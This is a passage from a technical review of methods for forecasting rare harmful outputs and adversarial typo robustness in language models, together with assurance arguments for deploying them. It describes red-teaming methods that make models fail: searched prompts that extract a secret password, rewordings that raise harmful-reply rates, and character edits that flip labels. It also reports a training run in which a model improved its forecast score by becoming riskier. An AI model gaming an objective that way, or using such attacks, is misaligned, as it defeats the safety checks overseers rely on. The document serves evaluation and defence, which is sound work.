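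1. For each test query, measure the elicitation probability *p*, which is the chance that a single reply shows the unwanted behaviour.
2. Convert it to a score, ψ = −log(−log *p*). The score rises with *p* and can take any value, so a forecast score always converts back to a probability between 0 and 1.
3. Take the ten highest scores. For each, estimate the share of queries that score at least as high, and fit a straight line to the logarithm of that share against the score.
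4. Extend the line to a share of 1/*n* to forecast the highest score among *n* queries, and convert it back to a probability.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate floods larger than any on record. Under fairly general conditions, the largest values in a sample follow one of three patterns. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel pattern, in which the logarithm of the share falls in a nearly straight line as the score rises.

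The line means that each tenfold increase in queries multiplies −log *p* by the same factor. Suppose the failure probability is 10⁻⁸ for the riskiest of 100 queries and 10⁻⁴ for the riskiest of 1,000. The exponent has halved, and if it halves again with each tenfold increase, the probability will be 10⁻² for the riskiest of 10,000 queries. For the riskiest of 100,000, a model that looked safe in testing would have a one-in-ten chance of failing.

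The risk can also be spread over many queries. If each of 100,000 queries has a one in 100,000 chance of producing a bad reply, no single query looks dangerous, but the chance of at least one bad reply is 63%. Jones and colleagues forecast this combined risk too.

The researchers tested the forecasts on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base versions of both. They had a language model write 100,000 requests for instructions about each of 19 dangerous substances. For each request, they mostly measured the probability that the tested model would produce one fixed harmful sentence, which takes a single run of that model. They then used samples of 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others.

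The forecasts missed by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, compared with 2.4 for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. They were within one order of magnitude 72% of the time. If the 1.7 average and the 72% describe the same forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. Larger test sets improved accuracy, and when 900 queries were used to forecast 90,000, 86% of forecasts were within one order of magnitude.

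A smaller test used a more realistic measure, the share of sampled replies that contained a key term. The average error was only 0.17 orders of magnitude, but there was less room for large errors because 100 to 500 replies per query are too few to measure very small probabilities.

The larger set of queries was at most about a thousand times the size of the test set. Jones and colleagues expect the method to extend to billions of queries, but they haven't shown that the linear trend holds at that scale. They also assume that queries in use come from the same distribution as those in the test. That assumption fails if people adapt their requests to what works.

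### Inputs that the sample lacks

The same method could use random edits of one text as its queries, with *p* as the probability of a wrong answer. For the text with 10,000 neighbours and one flip, the highest scores in a sample will give some warning if the model becomes gradually less sure as edits fall on more important words. But the flip might come from one misspelling that forms an unusual token, and the other neighbours' scores may then give no sign of it. A sample of 1,000 will usually miss that neighbour, so the line will describe only the harmless ones.

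A search is more likely than random sampling to find an input that makes the model fail, because it follows increases in the model's loss. However, it doesn't show how often that input will occur, because it would return the same altered text whether its typo was rare or common. Jones and colleagues note that searches may find failures too rare ever to occur in use and may miss common ones by exploring the wrong kind of input.

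In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) analysed why the extrapolated forecasts are wrong. Part of the error is noise that affects every model, and it tends to make forecasts fitted to ten scores too high. The usual formula treats the highest of 1,000 scores as a one-in-1,001 event, but its true rarity, averaged on a logarithmic scale, is nearer one in 1,800. The fitted scores therefore seem to rise faster with rarity than they do. This may be why Jones and colleagues' forecasts were too low only 34% of the time.

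The rest of the error depends on the model. The forecast can be too high or too low if the true tail bends away from a straight line, and far too low if the test set is missing a rare, risky kind of input. Schwarzer and Niekum built an example in which a model must keep a password secret. Prompts found by search made up 0.32% of the attempts to extract it, a share the researchers chose. At that rate, a test set of 44 prompts has about an 87% chance of containing none of them, while a deployment set of 891 has about a 94% chance of containing at least one.

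The forecasts were also too low on real data. Schwarzer and Niekum took user prompts marked as toxic and measured the probability that a model's reply begins with an offensive word. The forecast underestimated the highest probability for all eleven models tested, which had between 270 million and 32 billion parameters. In one case, chosen to illustrate a large error, the forecast from 250 prompts was 1.8 orders of magnitude below the highest probability in a set eight times as large.

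Their remedy is to train the model so that the forecast becomes accurate. They repeatedly split a large collection of prompts into a small test set and a large deployment set, use the test set to forecast results on the deployment set, and adjust the model to reduce the error. Without a constraint, a model can improve the forecast by becoming riskier. In one run, the forecast's squared error fell from 2.9 to 0.33 while the highest probability of leaking the password rose from 0.11 to over 0.5. The main version of the method therefore blocks adjustments that would reduce the error by raising a risk score.

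In the password game, this training reduced the squared error on new passwords by a factor of about 60, while training the model only to leak less reduced it by a factor of less than 6. But both kinds of training lowered the highest leak probability by about 40 orders of magnitude, which makes leaks so unlikely that the accuracy of the forecast hardly matters. In a second experiment, where an agent crosses a grid while avoiding traps, the error fell by a factor of 14, about the same as with ordinary training for better performance.

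The result on toxic prompts is smaller but more relevant to models that still carry some risk. A version of the training that changes the model as little as possible reduced the squared error by a factor of 3.2, and the typical error by a little under half. It improved the forecast for 33 of 40 new sets of prompts.

Training of this kind works only on the kinds of input it includes. The password model improved on searched prompts because its training data contained them. An isolated flip of a kind that nobody thought to include could still be far above the line.

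### Turning a search into a rate

Importance sampling combines a search's ability to find failures with an estimate of how often they occur. The tester draws inputs from a distribution *r* that favours failures, then gives each failure a weight to correct for this. If *Π* is the original distribution,

$$\Pr_{x \sim \Pi}[\text{failure}] = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim r}\left[\frac{\Pi(x)}{r(x)}\,\mathbf{1}[\text{failure on } x]\right]$$

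The last factor is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. In the example with one bad neighbour in 10,000, suppose a search has found that neighbour and the tester now draws it half the time. Each time it is drawn, it gets a weight of 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002. In 100 draws it comes up about 50 times, so the estimate is 50 × 0.0002/100 = 0.0001, the true flip rate. If *Π* matched real typing and the bad neighbour made up 5% of typos, the weight would be 0.05/0.5 = 0.1 and the estimate would be 0.05.

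Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested estimation methods on transformers with one, two and four layers. They drew random inputs from eight distributions, such as strings of English words, and estimated how often a particular token would be the model's top prediction. The true probabilities were between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. To measure them, they ran each model on about 4.3 billion inputs per distribution, then allowed each estimation method only 65,536 runs.

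One importance sampler adapts the coordinate-wise search that researchers use to find damaging strings. A competing method, which needs no examples of failure, splits the model's internal activity on each input into two parts and recombines parts from different inputs. This turns 65,536 samples into 4.3 billion artificial ones. Importance sampling gave better estimates than this method, and both beat plain sampling.

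If an importance sampler's search finds no failures, its estimate is zero, whatever the true rate is. Wu and Hilton give the extreme example of a model that computes a cryptographic hash of its input. Nobody can feasibly find an input that produces a chosen hash, but the probability that a random input does so is easy to estimate by treating the hash as random.

Parulekar and Liu (2026) found this problem to be serious when they repeated the comparison on the same models in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*. The importance samplers often returned zero for the rarest outputs. Wu and Hilton had adjusted every method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which turned zeros into positive numbers. A tester who needs these methods won't know the true probabilities, so Parulekar and Liu's unadjusted scores are a better guide to practical use.

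They also proposed a method that estimates the probability of a rare failure in stages. Each stage keeps the samples closest to failure and generates new ones near them. If six stages each keep a tenth of the samples, the estimated probability is one in a million. The samples are points in the model's internal activity rather than texts, so some may not correspond to any possible input.

Recombining parts usually gave estimates that were too high. The staged method's estimates were closer to the truth on average but varied more from one output to another. When Parulekar and Liu penalised overestimates and underestimates about equally, the staged method scored better for two of the three models and tied for the third. When they penalised underestimates much more heavily, recombination scored better because its errors were usually overestimates.

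### Rare replies to the same question

Jones and colleagues limited the computation their measurements needed by checking for one fixed sentence, but a model can give the same harmful information in many ways. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) estimate the probability that a model gives a harmful reply to a given query, whatever its wording. They add a vector to the model's internal activity that makes harmful replies more common, sample from this altered model, and use importance weights to recover the original model's rate. Their estimates matched those from plain sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer replies.

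They also sampled 10,000 replies to each of 313 harmful queries to see how much they would miss by sampling only one reply per query. The table gives the percentage of queries with at least one harmful reply.

| Model | One greedy reply | 10,000 random replies |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.6 | 99.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6 | 74.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6 | 63.9 |
| Phi-4 | 1.0 | 27.1 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.3 | 17.9 |

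Another model judged which replies were harmful, and at this scale even rare mistakes by the judge matter. If it wrongly flagged one harmless reply in 10,000, about 63% of queries would appear to have a harmful reply even if the tested model never gave one. The low figure for Olmo suggests that the judge makes this mistake less often, at least on Olmo's replies.

Angell and colleagues then had Grok-3 reword 309 of the queries in 25 ways each, without trying to make them more harmful. The rewording often changed the probability of a harmful reply by several orders of magnitude. For one query, Phi-4's estimated probability was about one in a million with the original wording and 19% with the version most likely to get a harmful reply. Plain sampling could confirm the 19% estimate, but checking the one-in-a-million estimate would take millions of replies.

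Finally, they used these estimates to forecast the risk from new queries. If a share *s* of queries have a harm probability above some threshold, the chance of getting at least one such query among *n* new ones is 1 − (1 − *s*)<sup>*n*</sup>. If *s* is one in 1,000, the chance is 63% for 1,000 queries. Forecasts based on 30% of the reworded queries closely matched the results on the other 70%.

This is a much easier test than Jones and colleagues' forecasts, because the new set was only 2.3 times the size of the old one. The researchers also seem to have split individual rewordings between the two sets at random. If so, nearly every query in the new set had another version in the old set, and the test provides little evidence about new kinds of requests.

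## Why worst-case and average-case results differ, and whether this is discontinuity

Chosen edits usually do more damage than random ones, but the gap varies widely between experiments. The table compares the main cases. Effects are losses of accuracy in percentage points unless otherwise noted.

| Source | Edit and how it was chosen | Model | Typical effect | Largest effect found | Exact worst case? |
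|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abad Rocamora and colleagues | One character, every option tested | Small news classifier | Not measured | 12.7 | Yes |
| Gan and colleagues | Four typos, random or searched | Mistral-7B | 2.6 | 11.9 | No |
| Chan and colleagues | 5% of tokens replaced, random or searched | Smallest GPT-2 | Loss up 0.89 | Loss up 1.46 | No |
| Jin and colleagues | Synonyms, in random or searched words | BERT | 17.7 | 74.5 | No |
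| Jia and colleagues | Synonyms from a fixed list, searched | Network trained for certificates | Not measured | About 6 | To within 0.8 |
| Wallace and colleagues | Three added words, searched | Small review classifier | Not measured | 57.1 | No |
| *Brittlebench* | Typing and spacing noise, random | Claude Opus 4.5 | 3.2 | 6.5, for the worst of six types | No |
| Hu and colleagues; *Confidence Is Not a Promise* | Character edits, searched; typos and mixed noise, random | Jev | 0.7 to 2.2 | 24.1% of correct decisions flipped | No |

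No row has both a measured typical effect and an exact worst case, so the full gap between the two is unknown for every model in the table. The two rows that come close to an exact worst case are both for small classifiers. For the larger models, the "largest effect" is only the largest found.

That figure depends on which part of the prompt the search could change. Gan and colleagues also tried an existing attack that put typos only in the instructions. It lowered Mistral-7B's accuracy by 0.1 points, less than random typos in the question did.

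### The number of neighbours

Worst-case and average-case results differ partly because a text has so many neighbours that at least one is likely to flip the answer, even if flips are very rare. If neighbours flipped the answer independently at a rate of one in 100,000, the longest AG-News text, with 85,686 one-character neighbours, would have a 58% chance of at least one flip. With four edits there are roughly 10¹⁸ neighbours, so even a rate of one in 10¹⁷ would make a flip almost certain.

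Real neighbours are far from independent because they share nearly all their text. About 83% of the AG-News texts that the small classifier labelled correctly had no bad neighbour one edit away.

Counting also can't explain why searches succeed so quickly. Finding a one-in-10¹⁷ flip by blind sampling would take about 10¹⁷ runs of the model, far more than any search uses. So the harmful edits must either be much more common than that or be possible to find from partial information, such as the gradient.

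### A gap without a jump

In *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) gave a more precise explanation for image classifiers. They added Gaussian noise to an image, changing each pixel value by a random amount drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. They then related μ, the share of noisy copies the model gets wrong, to *d*, the distance from the original image to the nearest image the model gets wrong.

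For a linear classifier, the boundary between right and wrong answers is flat. Only the part of the noise that points straight at the boundary matters, and its standard deviation is σ however many pixels the image has. This gives an exact relation, where Φ is the cumulative distribution of the standard bell curve:

$$d = -\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$$

For noise with σ = 0.1 and an error rate of 1%, the nearest error is about 0.23 from the original image. A small colour image has 3,072 pixel values, so a typical noisy copy is 0.1 × √3072 ≈ 5.54 from the original, more than 20 times as far as the nearest error. Reducing the error rate to one in a million would only move the nearest error out to 0.48.

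Neural networks don't have flat boundaries, so Ford and colleagues checked whether the relation held for several of them. For each image, they found the noise level that caused errors 1% of the time and searched for the nearest error. For most images, the distance to that error was close to the prediction. The network trained on adversarial examples deviated most, and its errors were farther away than predicted.

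One picture of a panda shows how rough the prediction can be. The model labelled 0.1% of noisy copies of the picture "miniature poodle", with noise that typically had a size of 31.4. The formula predicted that the nearest "miniature poodle" error would be at a distance of 0.246, and a search found one at 0.189. But a search that accepted any wrong label found an error at 0.024.

A related theorem holds for classifiers with boundaries of any shape. If a share μ of the noisy copies are errors, at least half of the copies lie within −σΦ⁻¹(μ) of an error (or are errors themselves, if μ is a half or more). A flat boundary is the best case because it reaches this limit. The theorem bounds distances from the noisy copies, so it doesn't show how far the clean image is from its nearest error.

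Ford and colleagues tested only images, and the formula doesn't carry over directly to text because a typo can't be made arbitrarily small. But a similar gap can arise in text without any sudden change in the model's scores. Suppose a typo in any of five particular words in a 100-word question lowers the margin by 0.3, typos elsewhere have no effect, and the effects add up. The table shows what four typos in different words would do.

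| Margin before the typos | Important words a set must hit | Random sets that flip the answer | Can a search flip it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1 | 19% | Yes |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1.2% | Yes |
| 0.8 | 3 | 0.024% | Yes |
| 1.0 | 4 | 0.00013% | Yes |
| 1.3 | 5 | None | No |

If a test had equal numbers of questions with these five margins, a search would flip 80% of the answers and random typos would flip 4%. Each typo in an important word has the same modest effect. The gap arises because a search can put all four typos in important words, while random typos rarely land there together.

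In the example, random typos flip answers with a margin of 0.2 fairly often, so these questions raise both the average-case and worst-case flip rates. Most of the gap between the two rates comes from questions with larger margins, where random typos rarely flip the answer but a search can find an edit that does. Researchers could check this on open models by recording the margin of each answer before editing the question. If margins explain most of the flips, random edits should mainly flip answers with the smallest margins, while searched edits should also flip answers with much larger ones.

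### One letter, several tokens

In the toy example, every harmful typo had the same effect. Real typos vary, partly because of the tokenizer. Take a tokenizer that has just four merge rules, in this order:

1. "t" and "o" become "to".
2. "a" and "l" become "al".
3. "t" and "al" become "tal".
4. "to" and "tal" become "total".

The word "total" goes through all four merges and becomes one token. Without the "a", the text is "totl". The first merge still applies but the other three don't, so the result is three tokens: "to", "t" and "l". Deleting one character has replaced one token and inserted two more.

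During training, the model learned a vector for "total" from the contexts in which that word appears, and the vectors for "to", "t" and "l" need not be close to it. A small edit to the text can therefore cause a large change in the input to the first layer. Later layers can often recover the intended word from the fragments and the context, which is presumably why most typos do little harm.

The tokenizer can't be the whole cause. The small classifiers of Abad Rocamora and colleagues read single characters, and for many inputs one edit could still flip the answer. Synonym swaps also flip answers, though they often just replace one whole token with another. Tokenization probably makes the effects of character edits more uneven, because some typos leave the tokens almost intact and others break up an important word.

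### Smooth between words

A transformer's calculations after the tokenizer are smooth. Marro and colleagues explored this using inputs that can't be typed. They asked Llama 3 "Are ★ red?", where ★ stood for a blend of the vectors for "apples" and "bananas". As the blend moved from one fruit to the other, the model's output shifted smoothly between "yes" and "no". When they asked for the most common colour of the blended fruit, several models answered "green" partway between the two.

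Marro and colleagues also varied the weight of tokens in the attention calculation. Their prompt contained the word "apple" four times and a question about how many fruits it mentioned. They multiplied each apple's weight by a number below 1, which they call the token's duration. As the duration fell, the most likely answer went from 4 to 3, 2 and 1, with gradual transitions between them. Over 200 counting tasks, the models gave nearly three times as many distinct answers as they would have by only counting tokens.

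These results are evidence against calling the model itself discontinuous. A function built from smooth parts is expected to be smooth, but it is surprising that the models give sensible answers at intermediate points, because they never saw such inputs in training.

The results provide little evidence about typos, however, because a user's edit jumps from one end of the path to the other. The answer should also change between "Are apples red?" and "Are bananas red?". A more relevant test would follow the path between two spellings of the same word. A gradual change in the answer over the whole path would mean that the two spellings are far apart for the model, while a change within a thousandth of the path would mean that the model's output is very steep at that point.

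### Attention without a finite constant

The best mathematical case for the word "discontinuity" is the proof in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih, 2020) that standard attention has no finite Lipschitz constant if its input vectors can be of any size.

The proof uses a token whose vector is zero. Attention scores are products of vectors, so this token has a score of zero with every token and gives them all equal weight, which makes its output their plain average. If its vector moves slightly away from zero, the weights rise for some tokens and fall for others. The more spread out the other vectors are, the faster the output changes.

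A case with three tokens and one number per token shows the effect. Let the numbers be 0, *r* and −*r*, with all the layer's weights equal to 1. The rate at which the first token's output changes with its own input is

$$\frac{1 + 2r^2}{3}$$

This is 1 when *r* is 1, 67 when *r* is 10, and 6,667 when *r* is 100. No single constant covers every *r*.

But the function has no jump for any value of *r*. The exponential function, which Kim and colleagues use as an example, is also continuous but has no finite Lipschitz constant, because it gets steeper without limit. The theorem therefore shows that the function's steepness has no limit over an unlimited range of inputs, which is different from discontinuity. Kim and colleagues also designed a variant of attention that compares vectors by distance instead of multiplying them, and this variant has a finite Lipschitz constant for any given text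 length.

Standard attention has a finite constant too once its inputs are bounded, and in a real transformer they are. Castin, Ablin and Peyré (2023), in *How Smooth Is Attention?*, point out that normalisation steps keep the vectors within a fixed radius *R*. For a text of *n* tokens, they proved that one attention head has a Lipschitz constant of at most

$$\sqrt{3}\,\|V\|\,\sqrt{\|A\|^2 R^4 (4n+1) + n}$$

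where *V* and *A* are matrices of learned weights. The bound grows roughly as √*n*, so a text four times as long can be about twice as steep.

Castin and colleagues then measured the local Lipschitz constant, which is the steepness around one input, on passages of up to 100 tokens from *Alice in Wonderland* and AG-News. In BERT it grew roughly as *n*<sup>1/4</sup>, where *n* is the number of tokens, so quadrupling the length multiplied it by about 1.4. For vectors they constructed to make the constant as large as possible, it grew as √*n*. The gap between typical and worst-case behaviour therefore appears even within a single layer. However, the constructed vectors may not correspond to any text, so an edit might never produce them.

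GPT-2's steepness, however, could grow faster than √*n* on real text, apparently because longer inputs had larger vectors. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which holds *R* fixed.

A finite bound can be too large to be useful. Castin and colleagues' measurements imply that ‖*A*‖*R*² is at least about 100 in BERT and GPT-2. At 100 tokens, the bound for one head is then about 3,500 times the norm of *V*. If that norm were 1, multiplying the bounds for twelve such layers would give more than 10⁴². Castin and colleagues also give a bound that doesn't depend on the number of tokens, but it contains an exponential factor that would exceed 10⁸⁶ for a single layer.

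The steepness at a particular input can be far lower. Luo and colleagues describe a newer local bound, due to Yudin and colleagues, that accounts for how attention divides its weight. The relevant factor is 0.5 when a token splits its attention evenly between two others, and about 0.02 when it gives one of them 99%. Attention is therefore steepest where the weights are evenly split, much as an answer is easiest to flip where the margin is small. This bound could show that many inputs are safer than the global constant suggests, but certifying a region with it would require checking every point there, including those where the attention shifts.

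### Continuity on average

Sun, Ma and colleagues (2024) argue in *Achieving Domain-Independent Certified Robustness via Knowledge Continuity* that Lipschitz continuity is the wrong property to require for text, because any distance between sentences has to depend on the task. "I am happy" and "I am sad" have the same grammatical structure but opposite sentiment, so a model should treat them alike in a grammar task and differently in a sentiment task.

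They measure distance inside the model instead. For an input *x*, they take other inputs *x′* from the data and compare the difference in loss with the distance *d<sub>k</sub>* between the two inputs' representations in layer *k*:

$$\sigma_k(x) = \mathbb{E}_{x'}\left[\frac{|\text{loss}(x) - \text{loss}(x')|}{d_k(x, x')}\right]$$

This quantity is called volatility. A model is knowledge continuous if its volatility, averaged over the data, is below some limit ε. This measure averages over pairs of inputs, whereas a Lipschitz constant depends only on the steepest pair, so a few very steep places hardly affect the average.

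The resulting guarantee is also about averages. Take a set of reference inputs that makes up a share *P* of the data, and look at the inputs within a distance δ of it. In the simplest version of the theorem, the share of these whose loss differs from that of other inputs by more than η on average is at most

$$\frac{\varepsilon\,\delta}{\eta\,(1-P)}$$

With ε = 0.02, δ = 1, η = 0.5 and *P* = 0.2, this is 5%. That 5% could include every edit that a search would find. Sun and colleagues consider it an advantage that the measure ignores untypical inputs, since many points inside the model correspond to no text, but those inputs are the main concern for someone worried about deliberately chosen edits.

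Even so, average smoothness seems to be related to robustness against a search. Across a range of language models, volatility explained 35% of the variation in how often TextFooler's synonym swaps succeeded. Training BERT to have low volatility raised its accuracy on IMDB reviews after this search from 47.9% to 75.1%, and slightly raised its accuracy on unedited reviews. Jin and colleagues' original search left BERT with 13.6% accuracy on the same dataset, so these figures depend heavily on the set-up.

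### Where the answer jumps

Greedy decoding does make the model's answer a discontinuous function of the input vectors, in the strict mathematical sense. On the path from "apples" to "bananas", the probabilities of "yes" and "no" change smoothly and cross at some point. Greedy decoding gives one answer just before the crossing and the other just after it, however small the step between them.

One such jump can change the rest of a long answer. In an example from Gan and colleagues, a maths problem contained "yar" for "year" and "haas" for "has". In its second step, the model reversed the relationship between the number of novels written this year and last year, and the later steps built on that mistake.

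Drawing tokens at random removes the jump, because the chance of each answer then varies smoothly with the token probabilities, but a small change in those probabilities can still change that chance greatly. Suppose an edit changes the next-token distribution by at most 1% at every step. Two 500-token answers, one drawn before the edit and one after, could still differ somewhere with probability up to 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 99%, even if they were drawn to agree as often as possible. Many of those differences would only affect the wording, but some could change the conclusion.

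### Which description fits

A flip by itself shows only that the decoded answer changed and that the scores moved by at least the margin, which may have been tiny. Most of the experiments report accuracy or flips, so they show that answers change abruptly, but not that the model's scores change steeply.

Scores recorded before and after an edit are better evidence of steepness. In the HotFlip example, changing "mood" to "mooP" lowered the classifier's probability for "World" from 57% to at most 5%. The classifier is therefore steep at that input, although nothing in the text's meaning justifies such a large drop.

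The experiments don't show that a transformer's probabilities are discontinuous. Any function of text meets the strict definition of continuity because text is discrete, and the probabilities vary smoothly with the input vectors. The greedily decoded answer is a discontinuous function of those vectors, but calling the whole model discontinuous wrongly suggests that no bound on its sensitivity could exist.

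Available proofs give no useful bound for ordinary transformers at the sizes used in practice, though they do for the small networks with constrained constants and for systems that average over random masks. An engineer needs such a bound to infer a model's behaviour between tested inputs, and knowing that the function is smooth doesn't provide one.

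## What each kind of evidence supports in an assurance argument

Ordinary transformers lack a useful proven bound on their sensitivity, so an organisation that wants to use such a model must rely mostly on searches and random samples. The value of this evidence depends on what the organisation wants to claim. A single harmful typo can refute a claim about the model's worst-case behaviour but hardly affect a claim about its average behaviour.

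### Claims, context and evidence

An assurance argument is a structured argument from evidence to the claim that a system is acceptably safe in a stated use. *Towards Assurance of LLM Adversarial Robustness using Ontology-Driven Argumentation* (Bueno Momcilovic, Buesser and colleagues, 2024) uses a standard notation to draw the argument as a tree. The main claim is at the top, the smaller claims that together support it are below, and the evidence is at the bottom. Notes attached to the claims give the conditions under which they should hold. Known attacks appear in the tree as counterclaims.

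A safety case is an assurance argument written out in full. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) sorts the evidence used for AI systems into seven families, including test results, formal methods and data from operation.

Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, uses a customer-support model to show how much context a reliability claim needs. The company accepts a particular version for conversations about disputed bills only if it is 95% confident that the probability of a serious failure in a conversation is below 2.5%. If conversations are independent and reviewers judge them correctly, 119 in a row without a serious failure would be enough. The sentence "The model is 97.5% accurate" doesn't specify the users, the model version, the unit being counted or the severity of the failures.

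The most important piece of context is usually the operational profile, the distribution of inputs that a system receives in use. Zhao separates how often people make a request from how they word it. If *P(d)* is the probability of request *d*, *K(x|d)* the probability that someone who makes it types the text *x*, and *F(x)* is 1 if the model fails on *x* and 0 otherwise, the failure probability is

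$$p = \sum_d P(d) \sum_x K(x \mid d)\, F(x)$$

Typos, synonyms and odd spacing belong in *K*. A sample of real messages already includes them, so a separate allowance for typos would count them twice.

### Three claims about one system

Imagine a clinic whose patients write in through an app. A model labels each message as emergency, same-day or routine. Staff see emergencies at once, but a routine message can wait two days. The clinic might want to make any of these claims:

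- **Typos:** the model never misses an emergency because of a typo.
- **Rate:** the model misses fewer than one in 100,000 emergencies.
- **Opponents:** the model resists someone trying to mislead it.

Suppose a tester changes "chest pain" to "chest pian" in one message, and the label changes from emergency to routine. The first row of the table shows how this label change affects each claim, and the other rows cover other kinds of evidence.

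| Evidence | Typos | Rate | Opponents |
|---|---|---|---|
| One confirmed flip | Refutes it | Barely matters, unless the typo is common | Weighs heavily against it |
| A strong search that finds no flip | Weak support | Almost irrelevant | Some support, up to the effort spent |
| A certificate covering all one-character edits of a message | Proves it for that message and those edits | Rules out one cause of misses | Rules out one method |
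| 300,000 emergencies from real use, none missed | Weak support | Strong support | Almost irrelevant |

The typo claim covers every typo in every emergency message, so one counterexample refutes it. Exhaustive testing can cover all one-character typos in last year's messages, but not in next year's. A certificate could cover each new message as it arrives. If the patient made one slip, one edit would undo it, so a certificate for every text within one edit of the typed message also covers the intended message. The clinic could pass uncertified messages to a nurse. This approach would require a model that can be certified, and the certified label could still be wrong for both the typed and intended messages.

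A missed emergency in the clinic's records refutes the typo claim only if the model would have caught it with the typo corrected. Otherwise, it counts against only the rate claim.

Levy, Ashrov and Katz (2025), in *Towards Robust LLMs*, measured how often one-character typos flip a model's label. They replaced each character in 1,821 film-review sentences with every other letter of the alphabet and tested two versions of BERT on the results. The two versions labelled 94.61% and 93.84% of the edited sentences correctly, so a random replacement flipped a correct label at most about 6% of the time. Charmer, which searches for damaging character edits, found a one-character edit that flipped the label for 64% of the sentences that another BERT model had labelled correctly. The comparison is rough because Charmer could also insert and delete characters, but it suggests how far apart the worst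 case and the average can be for the same kind of model.

The effect of "pian" on the rate claim depends on how often the typo occurs. Suppose that one in 1,000 emergency messages is worded like this one, and one in 500 of those contains the typo. The flip then causes two misses per million emergencies, a fifth of what the claim allows. If one in 20 contained the typo, the flip would cause 50 misses per million, enough to refute the claim on its own.

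Supporting the rate claim with a plain sample takes about 300,000 emergencies without a miss. A clinic with 20 emergencies a day would need 41 years to collect them. The miss rate also depends on whether it is measured per message or per emergency. If one message in 100 is an emergency, a model that misses one emergency in every 100,000 messages misses one in every 1,000 emergencies. Reviewers also have to decide which messages were emergencies, and at such low rates their mistakes could easily outnumber the model's.

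Levy and colleagues estimate a flip rate by fitting a bell curve to the runner-up's scores. On small networks, their estimate came within one percentage point of the exact rate. That is accurate enough to compare two models, but a one-point error would be 1,000 times the miss rate the clinic wants to rule out.

The opponent claim means little until the clinic says who the opponent is. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) ask what attackers want, what they know about the system and what inputs they can submit. The clinic's most likely opponent is a patient who wants an earlier appointment and can write "chest pain" instead of searching for a typo that works. Gilmer and colleagues make the same point about research on subtle stickers that stop self-driving cars from recognising a stop sign, since an attacker could knock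 the sign over instead.

Finding one flip is still strong evidence against the opponent claim, because an opponent needs only one and can share it. The evidence would be weaker if no plausible opponent wanted that particular mistake.

### The case for worst-case testing

Defenders of worst-case testing point out that opponents choose their inputs, so a low failure rate on ordinary inputs offers little protection. Gilmer and colleagues describe an experiment on artificial data in which an opponent could reliably find errors even though the model's error rate on ordinary inputs was below one in 100 million. That error rate is 1,000 times lower than the clinic's rate claim requires.

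The other argument is that a failed search is weak evidence, so testers need to search as hard as they can and prefer proofs where they exist. Gilmer and colleagues count 18 published defences for machine-learning models that later proved less robust than first reported, because the original tests had relied on searches that got stuck. One warning sign is a defence that appears to work better against an opponent with more freedom. Such an opponent can do anything a more restricted one can, so the search must have missed attacks that work. If a search with full access to the clinic's model found fewer flips than one that could see only the labels, the clinic should distrust the full-access search.

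*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) takes the worst-case position for AI safety as a whole. It argues that researchers must bound the probability and size of the worst outcomes, because severe failures are rare, data about them are sparse, and some inputs come from adversaries. It compares this with nuclear regulation, which requires several independent layers of protection. But a bound on probability requires a distribution of inputs, so this position also requires some account of how the system will be used.

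An average can also obscure large differences in risk between users. *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (2026) tested 34 models on medical questions. When the models had no supporting evidence to read, the average rate of high-risk errors per question was 12.0%. But more than half of the models made a high-risk error on each of the 15 worst questions, and 97.1% made one on a single question in that group. A patient whose symptoms resemble one of those questions faces a much higher risk than the average. This is a good reason to examine the worst questions, although it isn't evidence about typos.

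### The case for average-case testing

Those who prefer average-case testing argue that harm depends on what people send. Hiremath and Hiremath say that typical behaviour is more informative about average failure rates in deployment than the worst case is. That is true only if the random edits used in testing resemble the edits that occur in deployment.

Zhao supports the same position with evidence from ordinary software. He distinguishes debug testing, which looks for faults to fix, from acceptance testing, which estimates how often a system will fail in use. A study of nine large IBM products found that about a third of the observed faults each caused a failure only about once in 5,000 years of use. Fixing 100 such faults would prevent 0.02 failures a year, while fixing one fault that causes a failure every five years would prevent 0.2. A search for damaging typos may mostly find ones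 that would very rarely cause a failure in use, and counting them doesn't show how reliable the model is.

Gilmer and colleagues argue that even security researchers have focused too much on the worst small change. They describe a "test set attack", in which the attacker submits unaltered inputs until the model gets one wrong. Many defences against small changes make this attack easier because they lower accuracy on unaltered inputs.

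Gilmer and colleagues also tested a well-known defence for a model that reads handwritten digits. Many researchers had tried and failed to break it with small changes to the pixels. When Gilmer and colleagues instead drew a line at a random angle across each image, which leaves the digit readable, they needed a median of six attempts to cause an error, so the defence had held only against the small pixel changes its designers chose.

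One of the paper's authors, Ian Goodfellow, disagreed with part of this argument and set out his own view in a separate subsection. He thinks that the number of errors matters less for security than how easily an opponent can find and repeat them. He proposes choosing between models according to how often an attacker is likely to be present. Suppose a defence adds *c* percentage points of error on ordinary inputs and removes *b* points on attacked ones. It reduces the total error if the share of inputs that come from attackers is above

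$$\frac{c}{b + c}$$

With *c* = 1 and *b* = 13, the break-even share is 7.1%. The paper reports the same break-even share for one real defence.

This is a sensible way to combine the two kinds of measurement, but the share of attackers depends partly on how well the attack works. Patients who learn that a certain phrase gets them an earlier appointment will use it more often.

### When use changes, and when people try again

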